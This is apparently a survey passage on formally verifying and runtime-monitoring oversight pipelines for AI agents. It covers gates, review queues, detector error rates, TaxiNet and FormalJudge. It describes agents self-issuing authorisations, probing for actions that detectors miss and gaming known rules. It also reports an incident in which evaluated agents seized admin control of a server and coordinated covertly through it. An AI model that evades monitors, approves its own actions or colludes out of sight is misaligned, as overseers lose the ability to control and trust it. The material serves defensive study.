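The method was applied to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs a graph of steps and uses the model's output to select the next edge. The verified loop accepts four kinds of action. It reads files only inside a set folder, calls only tools on an approved list and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. The limits on files, tools and steps are all safety properties, and none involves a human reviewer. Verifying the step limit does not prove that a run ends, because a run can stay within the limit while waiting for a model call that never returns.

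Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny verified each path through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. One of the four runs produced an empty guarantee. The workflow searched documents, but the specification template had a list for tool calls and none for documents. The model that wrote the specification had seen the code, and it left the tool-call list empty. The guarantee that every tool call was on the approved list was then true because there were no tool calls. The specification passed all three quality checks, including one for vacuity. In another run, a model without access to the code used the tool-call list to represent documents, which gave a meaningful guarantee.

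The theorem depends on complete mediation, so it does not cover effects that bypass the framework's declared actions. It also does not cover errors in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. It does not cover timing or concurrency either, although the example pipeline has to handle a reviewer's late approval arriving while the gate is refilling a slot.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one action is "run any shell command", the proof can show that every command went through the framework, but it cannot limit what the commands do.

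### What each method combines and trusts

| Work | What it combines | Liveness | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | A workflow graph and policy automata | Only that an exit remains possible | The extracted graph, the framework's behaviour, no later changes |
| *AgentVerify* | Families of requirements; in one variant, four modules | A response template, run with a limit of 50 steps | The recorded events and the hand-made map from events to states |
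| Moon and Varshney | A specification and a program that refines it | None | The policy, the declared actions as the only route to effects, Dafny and its compiler |

Only the assume-guarantee variant of *AgentVerify* combines modules through contracts, and it performed poorly. Refinement connects a program to its specification, which is a different task from connecting a gate to a queue. An operator could still use refinement to establish the gate's contract and a graph search to look for paths around the gate, then combine the contracts using assume-guarantee rules.

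### When the extracted model is wrong

Edges in the graph that the real workflow lacks may cause false alarms, and missing edges can produce false proofs. In LangGraph, for example, a step can name its successor in the value it returns, so a tool that read only the declared connections would miss that route.

Xavier and colleagues tested their extractors on 27 small cases built from stand-ins for framework objects. The extractors found every node and edge, but they identify human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. They would classify a human step called "security_review" as a model call and raise a false alarm. They would also classify a model step called "humanize_reply" as human, so a path through it to a sensitive tool could pass the check without human review.

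Even a correct graph omits much of what the framework does. Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the connections alone. The rest depended on how steps behave, for instance when two parallel steps write to the same field and the framework keeps only the last value. If two detectors examine the same action in parallel and write their verdicts to one field, a clearance could erase a flag even though every connection in the graph is correct.

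Their tool, APSIS, records such behaviour along with the graph. On 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions, it had a precision of 91% and found 84% of the bugs, including 46 that its structural checks alone missed. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. Because it missed the other 16% of bugs in the test, a workflow may still have bugs when APSIS reports none.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, notes that static methods need a finite graph fixed in advance, whereas most deployed agents plan as they go. This matters less for an oversight pipeline than for the agent it oversees, because the gate, queue and reviewers can keep the same connections while the agent, as part of their environment, plans freely. The review gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence that graph checks find defects quickly, because it comes only from the 18 workflows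 by Xavier and colleagues. It found no method that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the requirements mean and keeping the agent useful.

Some frameworks let a running workflow add agents or change its transitions, and an earlier check does not cover the new graph. The operator can forbid such changes or run the check again after each one. If the check takes a fraction of a second, the gate could hold all actions until the new graph passes.

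## Watching the pipeline while it runs

A check before deployment covers a model of the pipeline, and the model may be wrong. Runtime verification checks the running pipeline, using a program called a monitor to compare its events with a formula. The monitor can catch a clearance that erased a flag, or a tool that someone connected after the last check. But it examines only one run, and only the part that has already happened.

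After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, define them by looking at all infinite continuations of the log so far:

- Satisfied: every continuation satisfies the formula.
- Violated: no continuation satisfies it.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

### A monitor for no-bypass

For a single action, no-bypass needs an automaton with three states. It starts in "held". From there, a clearance or approval moves it to "released", an execution moves it to "bypassed", and any other event leaves it in "held". Once it reaches "released" or "bypassed", it stays there. "Released" means no-bypass is satisfied, because the clearance or approval stays on record and no later event can make that action's execution a bypass.

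No-bypass covers every action, so the monitor starts a new copy of the automaton at the first event that names an action. One copy in "bypassed" violates the requirement. Here is a log of six events about two actions, a and b:

| Event | Copy for a | Copy for b | Verdict on no-bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. propose a | held | | undecided |
| 2. clear a | released | | undecided |
| 3. propose b | released | held | undecided |
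| 4. flag b | released | held | undecided |
| 5. execute a | released | held | undecided |
| 6. execute b | released | bypassed | violated |

The pipeline ran b while b was waiting for review, and an approval at event 7 would not change the verdict. Without event 6, the verdict would still be undecided, because the agent can always propose another action that gets past the gate.

This monitor reports the bypass only after b has run. To prevent the bypass, something has to hold b while the monitor checks whether running it next would be a bypass.

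### Why eventual review stays undecided

Eventual review, □(flag ⇒ ◇decide), requires that every flag eventually gets a decision. No finite log can prove or refute this property, so a monitor's verdict on it stays undecided however many events are logged. Amjad and colleagues prove the same for requests and acknowledgements in general, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a property.

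A property is monitorable if a monitor can reach a definite verdict on it. Researchers disagree about how often the monitor must be able to do so. Amjad and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy, with proofs that a computer has checked. These are three of them:

- Weakly monitorable: at least one finite log leads to a definite verdict.
- Monitorable in the sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart: after every finite log, a definite verdict is still possible.
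- Strongly monitorable: every trace leads to a definite verdict after finitely many events.

Eventual review does not meet even the weakest definition of monitorability. All safety properties, including no-bypass and timely resolution, meet the middle definition. But no-bypass is not strongly monitorable, because a monitor can never confirm that a run with no bypass so far will continue without one.

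A requirement can be monitorable even though its monitor misses an entire kind of failure. Suppose a requirement says that the gate must hold every flagged action until a reviewer decides, and that a reviewer must eventually decide. After any log, the gate could still release a flagged action too early, so a definite verdict is always possible and the requirement is monitorable under the middle definition. Yet the monitor would never report a flagged action that waits forever. Operators therefore need to know which violations a monitor can report, as well as whether the requirement is monitorable.

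A monitor can provide useful information even when its verdict is undecided. Formula progression rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. When the detector flags case 12, progression adds ◇decided(12) to the formula, then removes it once case 12 is decided. The remaining formula is therefore a list of open cases. It might show the operator that 40 cases are waiting and that the oldest dates from Monday, although none of them violates eventual review.

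With a deadline, the monitor can then report any case open for longer than T. This condition concerns only the past, since it requires that no action flagged more than T ago is still unresolved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise classes the rule that an alarm goes off within k steps as a past-time property. A monitor can also enforce a deadline by triggering the default denial when time runs out. It cannot enforce eventual review, which has no deadline, because it never reaches a point where it must step in.

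### Turning assumptions into alarms

A modular proof applies to the running pipeline only while every module's assumptions are true. A monitor can check many of them:

| Assumption | What shows a violation | Module at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each action gets at most one flag | A second flag for the same action | Detector |
| No two reviewers have the same action | A second take with no return in between | Queue |
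| Each ruling names the action in the slot | A ruling that names a different action | Detector or reviewers, whichever issued it |
| An action stays in its slot until a ruling names it | The slot is empty or has new contents too early | Gate |

The contracts state which module has to make each assumption true, so a violation shows which module is at fault. If a new version of the detector starts to resend flags, the monitor reports the first duplicate, possibly before two reviewers have ruled on the same action. Without the monitor, the operator might notice only that the gate ran a command nobody approved, and would probably investigate the gate first.

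One fault often causes others, so the order of the violations matters. Under the contracts used to prove no-bypass, a module must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. If a reviewer denies the wrong action at event 50 and the gate discards that slot's contents at event 51, only the reviewers module has broken its contract. If both guarantees fail at event 50, both modules have broken their contracts, because each module's assumption still held at event 49.

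ContrAgent, the tool in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, evaluates contracts in this way while an agent works. At each point in a session, a contract has the value IDLE, ACTIVE or FAIL.

Some assumptions are harder to observe. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) combines proofs before deployment with monitoring afterwards. Its monitor cannot check the contract's assumption directly, so it checks a related assumption inside the component's code. The two do not match exactly, so some violations go undetected. The example pipeline has the same gap if its log records only events. If a fault in the gate altered the command in slot 7 while a reviewer was reading it, the log would not show the change. To make the change detectable, the gate would have to log a hash of the slot's contents at the proposal and again at the ruling.

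A runtime monitor cannot check fairness assumptions. For example, "a reviewer who has a case eventually decides it" has the same form as eventual review, so the monitor never reaches a verdict on it either. The operator can instead monitor whether reviewers meet their 30-minute limit.

### Several monitors on one agent

Different monitors need different information. A monitor for no-bypass needs the events and the actions recorded in them, but one that checks outgoing reports for passwords needs the text, which the operator may not want to share more widely. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, presents AgenticRV, a software layer that gives each monitor its own filtered view of one event stream. AgenticRV combines the monitors' verdicts into a decision, such as whether to allow or block a tool call.

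The interface makes several assumptions explicit. One is that each monitor's view is sufficient, meaning that any two logs with the same view must have the same correct verdict. A view that omits which action each event concerns is insufficient for checking no-bypass, because approving a and executing b would look the same as approving and executing a. Filtering can also distort rules that count steps. If a rule requires an approval within the last six steps, discarding steps can make an older approval appear recent enough.

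Developers must specify where the software can hold an operation and where it can only observe one. They must also distinguish attempted operations from those that took effect. If a blocked attempt puts a monitor into a permanent violation state, and the policy blocks every operation in that state, the agent can no longer take even harmless actions. A monitor that controls a gate should therefore check the current request against the operations that took effect, while the audit log keeps a record of the blocked attempt.

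Ferrando proves that the monitors prevent every unsafe effect under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point that can hold it.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time.
3. A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe effect before its release.
4. A rejection or a failure reliably blocks the effect.

The second condition excludes cases like the two purchases that each fit the budget but together exceed it.

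Ferrando tested two monitors on a workflow for responding to security incidents. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair. The other monitor checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. Seven scripted sequences contained 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. All six unsafe calls ran when there were no monitors, two ran with either monitor alone, and none ran with both. The monitors blocked none of the 28 safe calls.

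A second test split the workflow between two systems, one that recorded approvals and one that sent reports. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the monitor's view, it accepted an approval for one incident and let through a report about another. When the monitor could not see the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. These scripted tests show that the monitors work together, but they do not measure how often real agents make unsafe calls.

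*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of combining three monitors, which check locations, the order of events and the meaning of text. The researchers designed nine multi-step attacks on an agent that plans medical evacuations. Seven attacks succeeded against each monitor alone, and three succeeded against the best pair. None succeeded against all three when the system also blocked suspected violations. In 400 randomised scenarios, the combination caught every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence.

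Blocking reduced deliveries in a separate simulation of 400 missions. Without monitors, a planner that ignored the rules delivered every medical record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With monitors, the planner broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records, giving up only where it could reach no permitted destination. The system's rules cannot express liveness requirements, such as that a casualty eventually reach a surgeon.

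### Missing events and clocks that disagree

A monitor can reach the wrong verdict if its log is incomplete. It will flag a legitimate execution as a bypass if the log is missing the approval, and it will miss a real bypass if the log is missing the execution.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of these errors are unavoidable when a violation involves events from several sources and an attacker can suppress messages. Suppose two gates report purchases against a shared budget of $100,000. The monitor has received a report of a $60,000 purchase from one gate and nothing from the other. The second agent may have bought nothing, or it may have spent $45,000 and an attacker removed the record. The monitor has the same data in both cases, so either definite verdict would be wrong in one of them. If it has to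 answer by a deadline, it must be allowed to answer "unknown".

"Unknown" differs from "undecided". The missing record already exists and may still arrive, whereas eventual review stays undecided even with a perfect log.

If each module gives its events sequence numbers, a monitor that receives number 8 without number 7 can tell that an event is missing. This does not work for the last event before a quiet period, because no later number arrives to reveal the gap. Each module therefore also sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals that includes the time and the number of its latest event. The monitor has to use its own clock to notice a missing heartbeat, because a fault that stops a module from sending events also stops its heartbeats.

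Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested both measures, sequence checks and a timer, on four robots whose missions a language model had planned. Over nine incidents, a central monitor that used whatever data arrived gave three false all-clears, while one with both measures gave none. Without sequence checks it gave one when a message was lost, and without the timer it gave two when someone jammed a robot. The heartbeats made up less than 7% of the traffic (24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period), but leaving them out led to false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

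The modules themselves should assign the sequence numbers. If a central log assigns them and fails before forwarding everything, its replacement starts a new sequence, and the lost entries leave no gap in the numbering.

The monitor might still report that all is well after a module fails but before it misses a heartbeat. To avoid this, the monitor can date each verdict to the latest time up to which every module has confirmed its events. If the review service fails at 14:06, the verdict "No bypass up to 14:05" remains true, and an operator reading it at 14:30 can see that it is 25 minutes old.

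If clocks are out of sync, events can appear in the wrong order. If the review software's clock is two seconds fast, an approval given just before an execution may have the later timestamp, and the monitor will report a bypass that never happened. If the clock is slow, an approval given after an unauthorised execution may appear to come first, hiding the bypass. To check no-bypass, the monitor can use the order in which the gate received the ruling and ran the action, which requires only one clock.

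Deadline checks need a margin if the flag and the decision have timestamps from different clocks. If the clocks differ by up to a minute and the deadline T is 60 minutes, a measured wait of 59 minutes or less meets the deadline and one of more than 61 minutes violates it. For a measured wait between those values, it is unknown whether the deadline was met.

### Checking that the monitor still works

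A crashed monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor when nothing is wrong. The monitor therefore needs its own heartbeat, which should go to a separate program on another machine. To find out whether the pipeline and its monitor still do their jobs, the operator can also plant test cases:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat from the monitor | The monitor was running and could send messages | Whether it is still reading the log |
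| Heartbeat with the number of the last event read | The monitor had read the log up to that event | Whether it would recognise a violation |
| Planted log entry for an unapproved execution | The monitor recognises this violation and raises an alarm | Whether real executions reach the log |
| Planted flag in the queue | The queue delivered this case and a reviewer decided it | Whether the detector still flags anything |
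| Planted suspicious action at the gate | This action got from the detector to a decision | Whether other harmful actions would |

The planted action should be harmless, such as deleting an empty directory, in case the gate executes it. The test should count only a reviewer's decision as success, because the timer would deny the action even if every reviewer had left.

If the operator plants one case an hour and expects a decision within 60 minutes, they will detect a complete stoppage of reviews within two hours. The planted cases take up one of the 24 decisions that four reviewers can make in an hour, or about 4% of their time. The tests should vary in severity, because a high-priority test may pass while low-priority flags wait indefinitely. Reviewers who recognise the tests may also handle them faster than real cases. However many tests succeed, they don't prove that reviewers will eventually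 reach every flag, because each result concerns only the planted case.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found that the rules in their evacuation system were sound, but three of the five tools that could store a record bypassed the location check. They discovered each bypass by accident, then added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with every such tool and checks that each attempt is refused. An operator could test every known route to a protected action in the same way.

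They also found that the agent could issue the authorisation it needed and then act on it. They fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and ignoring any from the agent itself. A monitor for no-bypass also needs to know who issued each approval, because otherwise an agent that can write to the log could approve its own actions.

### Language models as monitors

An operator could also ask a language model to read the log instead of using automata. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested how well this works. They gave models artificial logs with steps such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked whether one event occurred and another followed later. The two events were between 1 and 1,000 steps apart.

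Smaller models became less accurate once the gap reached about ten steps, and their accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate on this simple rule, but when the rule had many branches, they also got worse as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when a model had to check up to 20 rules at once. In a pipeline, hundreds of events may separate a flag from its decision.

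The study used seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B. All date from 2024 or 2025, and current models can probably handle longer gaps between events. An automaton can handle a gap of any length because it stores only its current state.

Alamdari and colleagues propose TRAC, a method in which a language model labels what happens at each step and formula progression checks the order of events. They compared it with language models that judged whole logs of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in text simulations. Even with small models as labellers, TRAC matched or beat the largest models working alone. Giving the judging models correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising what happened.

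TRAC can also act before a violation. One version simulates the agent's next three steps, and if a violation looks likely, it picks a safer output, adds a warning to the prompt or switches to a more cautious model. For every agent and environment tested, at least one of these interventions reduced violations.

The proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels. Labelling was about 98% or 99% accurate on the cooking and science logs, except for Qwen's 87% on cooking, but only 77% to 79% accurate on the delivery logs. The example pipeline mostly avoids labelling errors because its software records flags, takes and approvals directly. A rule that depends on what messages mean, such as "the agent tells the user before it deletes a file", would still need a model to label them, and one wrong label could make the monitor report a false violation or miss a real one.

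## Detectors and reviewers that make mistakes

A model that labels events wrongly can mislead a monitor, and the example pipeline's detector and reviewers can be wrong too. An operator can prove that reviewers decide every flagged action, or that the gate denies it in time. But the operator also wants the detector to flag every dangerous action and the reviewers to judge it correctly. Nobody has a specification of a learned detector or a human reviewer that a proof could use, so the operator can only estimate how often they get it right.

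### The alert of June 27, 2026

OpenAI's alert about network scanning shows the difference. On-call staff investigated it and did not see a need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, they linked the scanning to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym and also found that the agents were using an internal package server as an improvised message board.

This alert was eventually reviewed, so the eventual-review property held, but oversight still failed. The alert may have looked harmless because a hacking test might be expected to produce some scanning.

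The activity continued until the package server failed late on July 4. An alert on July 5 led to a second investigation, which found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. Responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with each other. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluations only after another alert on July 19. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

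Besides setting response deadlines, OpenAI is drawing up rules on who may pause a run and which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, finding the message board on June 27 would have been reason enough to escalate, whatever the on-call staff thought of it. The rule makes part of the judgement checkable, since a log can show whether a case that responders marked as "coordination" reached the right people, but responders still have to recognise the coordination themselves.

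### Two detectors that each miss 10%

An operator with an unreliable detector might add another. OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, but two separately built detectors can still make the same mistakes.

Suppose two detectors examine every action, either can flag it, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are statistically independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If nothing is known about how their errors are related, the miss rates a and b give only these limits:

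max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ min(a, b)

Here the share can be anything from 0 to 10%. The table shows three possible results of a test with 1,000 dangerous actions:

| Relation between the errors | Both miss | Only detector A misses | Only detector B misses | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

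Each detector misses 100 actions in every row, so we cannot distinguish the three cases by testing the detectors separately. Adding a third detector with the same miss rate would lower the combined miss rate to 0.1% if misses were independent, but the upper limit would stay at 10%.

Errors often overlap because some actions are hard for any detector to recognise. Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are easy and each detector misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each misses 42%. Each detector still misses 10% overall. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss

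0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² ≈ 3.6%

This is more than three times the 1% that multiplication gives. The overlap may be larger if both detectors use the same language model. An agent trying to evade them can also look for actions that both miss, and then the average over ordinary test cases no longer applies.

A second detector also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, together they flag between 5% and 10%, and the same reviewers have to deal with these false alarms.

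### Errors from detector to reviewer

Separate error rates are more useful where both stages have to work. A dangerous action gets through if the detectors miss it or if a reviewer wrongly approves it. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the detectors miss, and e the share of flagged dangerous actions that reviewers approve. Then

share that gets through = m + (1 − m)e

With m = 10% and e = 20%, 28% of dangerous actions get through. The formula does not assume that detector and reviewer errors are independent, because e counts only dangerous actions that the detectors flagged. An operator who tests reviewers on training cases may get a different e, since the flagged cases could be easier or harder. If e instead covers all dangerous actions, including those the detectors miss, at most m + e = 30% get through.

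The reviewers' error rate may also depend on their workload. Suppose one detector misses 10% of dangerous actions and reviewers approve 10% of those it flags, so 19% get through. Adding a second detector cuts the misses to 5%, but its extra flags leave reviewers less time per case, and their error rate rises to 16%. Now 20.2% of dangerous actions get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16), slightly more than before.

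The operator therefore has to measure some things together:

- how many dangerous actions all the detectors miss, by running them on the same test actions;
- how often reviewers misjudge the cases that these detectors flag;
- how that error rate changes as the queue gets longer;
- how all these figures differ between kinds of task.

An operator can plant dangerous test actions to estimate how often both detectors miss the same action, but a small test gives only a loose bound. If at least one detector catches each of 100 test actions, the operator can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 test actions without a joint miss. The result also applies only to dangerous actions like those in the test.

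### TaxiNet: replacing the network with its error rates

Researchers who verify vehicles have already included learned components in modular proofs. Two studies from 2023 used TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

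In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model the camera and the neural network, TaxiNet, as a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. For an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the table therefore gives these three outputs probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

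Combining this table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft gives a Markov chain, in which the present state determines the probability of each next state. A model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft breaks a requirement within a given number of steps. The table's size depends on the number of possible answers, not the size of the network. A table for the example pipeline's detector would need only four entries, because each action is either dangerous or harmless and the detector either flags or clears it.

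The researchers also added a check that reads values inside the network and rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed. On those, TaxiNet's accuracy was 76% for the angle and 66% for the position, compared with 70% and 62% without the check. The check lowered the probability that the system would break a requirement, and the probability of aborting was very small.

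The results assume that the test pictures are representative and that conditions do not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues also treated errors in position and angle as independent to keep the model simple, and noted that a joint table would be more precise.

### What happened when they separated light from dark

Three of the same researchers later worked on changing conditions. In Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, the group divided the pictures into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. The following figures are upper limits on the probability of an error within 40 steps, if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

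| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The combined table gives a figure ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness. It treats the light as if it could change at random at every step, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark.

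Darkness can also make two networks fail on the same pictures. If both networks have these accuracies, half the pictures are dark, and the errors are independent within each kind of light, each network gets 27.4% of all pictures wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 7.5% as the share that both get wrong, but the true share is 11.0%. A detector that works well on coding tasks and badly on financial ones would cause the same problem if the operator looked only at its average accuracy.

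To combine successive stages, Watson and colleagues use contracts with error limits. Suppose one stage fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the system in a condition that the next stage's contract accepts. If the next stage then fails with probability at most ε′, the probability that either fails is at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

This equals ε + (1 − ε)ε′, the same form as the sum for detectors and reviewers. The errors need not be independent, because ε′ must hold for every condition the earlier stage may leave when it succeeds. For reviewers, the contract would have to hold for every mix of cases and every workload the detectors may produce.

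### TaxiNet: finding the weakest assumption

The other 2023 study did not use error rates to prove safety. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed which sequences of answers from the network keep the aircraft safe:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft, and let the network give any answer at any time.
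2. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work backwards to find the answers after which the network can no longer prevent such a state.
4. Forbid those answers.

What remains is the weakest assumption. The system is safe with a given network if and only if that network satisfies it.

The assumption allows harmless mistakes. For example, if the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible answers are safe. Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left.

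Nobody can feasibly prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption for every possible picture, so the researchers used the assumption as a runtime monitor that stops the system at a violation. Such a monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. This assumption had 7 states in their coarsest model, where the controller and aircraft together had 99, and 301 states in their finest, where the controller and aircraft had 92,709.

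A model checker confirmed that the system with the monitor never breaks either safety requirement. But as the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1. A more accurate network slows this increase, so the aircraft keeps moving for longer while the monitor keeps it safe. Default denial involves the same trade-off between safety and continued operation.

If the example pipeline had to ensure that no dangerous action runs, the weakest assumption would be that the detector never clears a dangerous action and the reviewers never approve one. A monitor cannot check this assumption without a way to identify dangerous actions. TaxiNet's monitor works because its designers modelled how each steering command moves the aircraft, but an operator rarely has such a model of everything an agent's commands can do.

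An operator can weaken the assumption by making mistakes easier to undo. If the gate keeps a copy of every deleted directory for 30 days, a wrongly cleared deletion causes no permanent loss as long as someone notices it in time. Pasareanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, list "Assumptions for LLMs?" as future work, leaving open whether researchers could compute useful assumptions for language models.

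### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can also prove as much as possible about a learned system and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives each component a contract and supports it with a proof, simulation tests or a stated assumption. The tool combines the results into a probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

One example is a car that must brake before it hits the car in front. It estimates the distance with a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's value is wrong. The engineers can prove this case and use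 their tests for the others. Vin and colleagues got a stronger guarantee this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

The proof about the median does not assume that errors are independent. By the same reasoning, if two of three voting detectors provably flag every command that deletes files outside the project folder, the majority flags every such command, whatever the third detector does. For other commands, the operator still needs to test the detectors together. The tool checks only finite traces, so it cannot establish eventual review for a pipeline that runs without end.

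### FormalJudge: a model finds the facts and a solver applies the rules

A detector can also use formal logic for part of its work. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a requirement into small facts and establish each one from an agent's log. The model also writes rules for combining the facts in Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney used, and a solver works out the verdict.

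Suppose a user asks for a trip within $800 and wants the hotel booking to begin the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but the flight arrives on March 16 and the booking begins on March 15. The system extracts the two amounts and the two dates, and the solver finds that the agent kept to the budget but broke the date rule. A language model that judges the whole log at once might overlook the one-day difference.

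The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe use of tools, VitaBench covers users' constraints on services such as travel and food delivery, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results when a tool fails. These are average accuracies over seven agent models:

| Benchmark | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
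|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The gains over direct judgement are about 16, 9 and 28 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6%. In a separate test on Deceivers, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

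The largest gain may owe a lot to how the researchers built the test. They made the deceptive cases by breaking the agent's tools and counted a run as deceptive if the agent still gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules is nearly the same condition:

tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed

An operator who does not know in advance how an agent will deceive cannot write such a fitting rule.

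According to the paper's appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 produced the labels on VitaBench and was also the judge. If the model misunderstands a constraint in the same way both times, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which may break a requirement into the wrong facts or extract a fact incorrectly. The solver cannot correct either mistake. For Deceivers, the model answers 15 yes-or-no questions about each run. If each answer is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 15 are right in about 74% of runs. Without independence, the figure is still at least 70%. Not every wrong answer changes the verdict. The model also reads the agent's own text to establish some facts, so an agent that misleads it about one of them may escape detection.

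The method can also help agents correct themselves. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the formal rules and an explanation of what it had violated, its safety score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 30.8% to 49.4%. An operator who gives agents the detector's rules should keep other tests the agents have not seen, because an agent could learn to satisfy the rules while still doing harm they do not cover.

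### The Composable Assurance Framework

Large systems have many such test results, and each new version of a component may make some of them out of date. The framework in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) stores each result as a machine-readable record of the property tested, the measurement method, the value, the evidence and the test conditions. A hash ties the record to one version of the dataset or model. When a component changes, the framework rechecks only the records that depend on it.

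The framework has three kinds of rule for deriving new records from old ones.

Propagation carries a property through a change. In Zhao's example, adding 2,000 new documents with an accuracy of 0.80 to 8,000 with an accuracy of 0.95 gives a collection with a weighted average of 0.92. That average is correct for the whole collection, but if users mostly ask about the new documents, the accuracy they get is closer to 0.80. A change may also call for a different property. For instance, when a model is trained on a dataset that contains no personal data, that property becomes a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data.

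Aggregation combines components that work side by side. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the framework takes the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. The estimate is conservative if one correct model is enough, because the system is then right at least 80% of the time. It can be too high if a tie counts as a failure, because both models must then be right, and if their errors fall on different inputs, that happens only 40% of the time.

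Dependency makes one claim conditional on others. For example, a chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its documents have passed an accuracy check and its search component finds enough of the relevant ones. For judgements that can't be expressed as a number, Zhao proposes requiring an expert to sign a review before the system is deployed.

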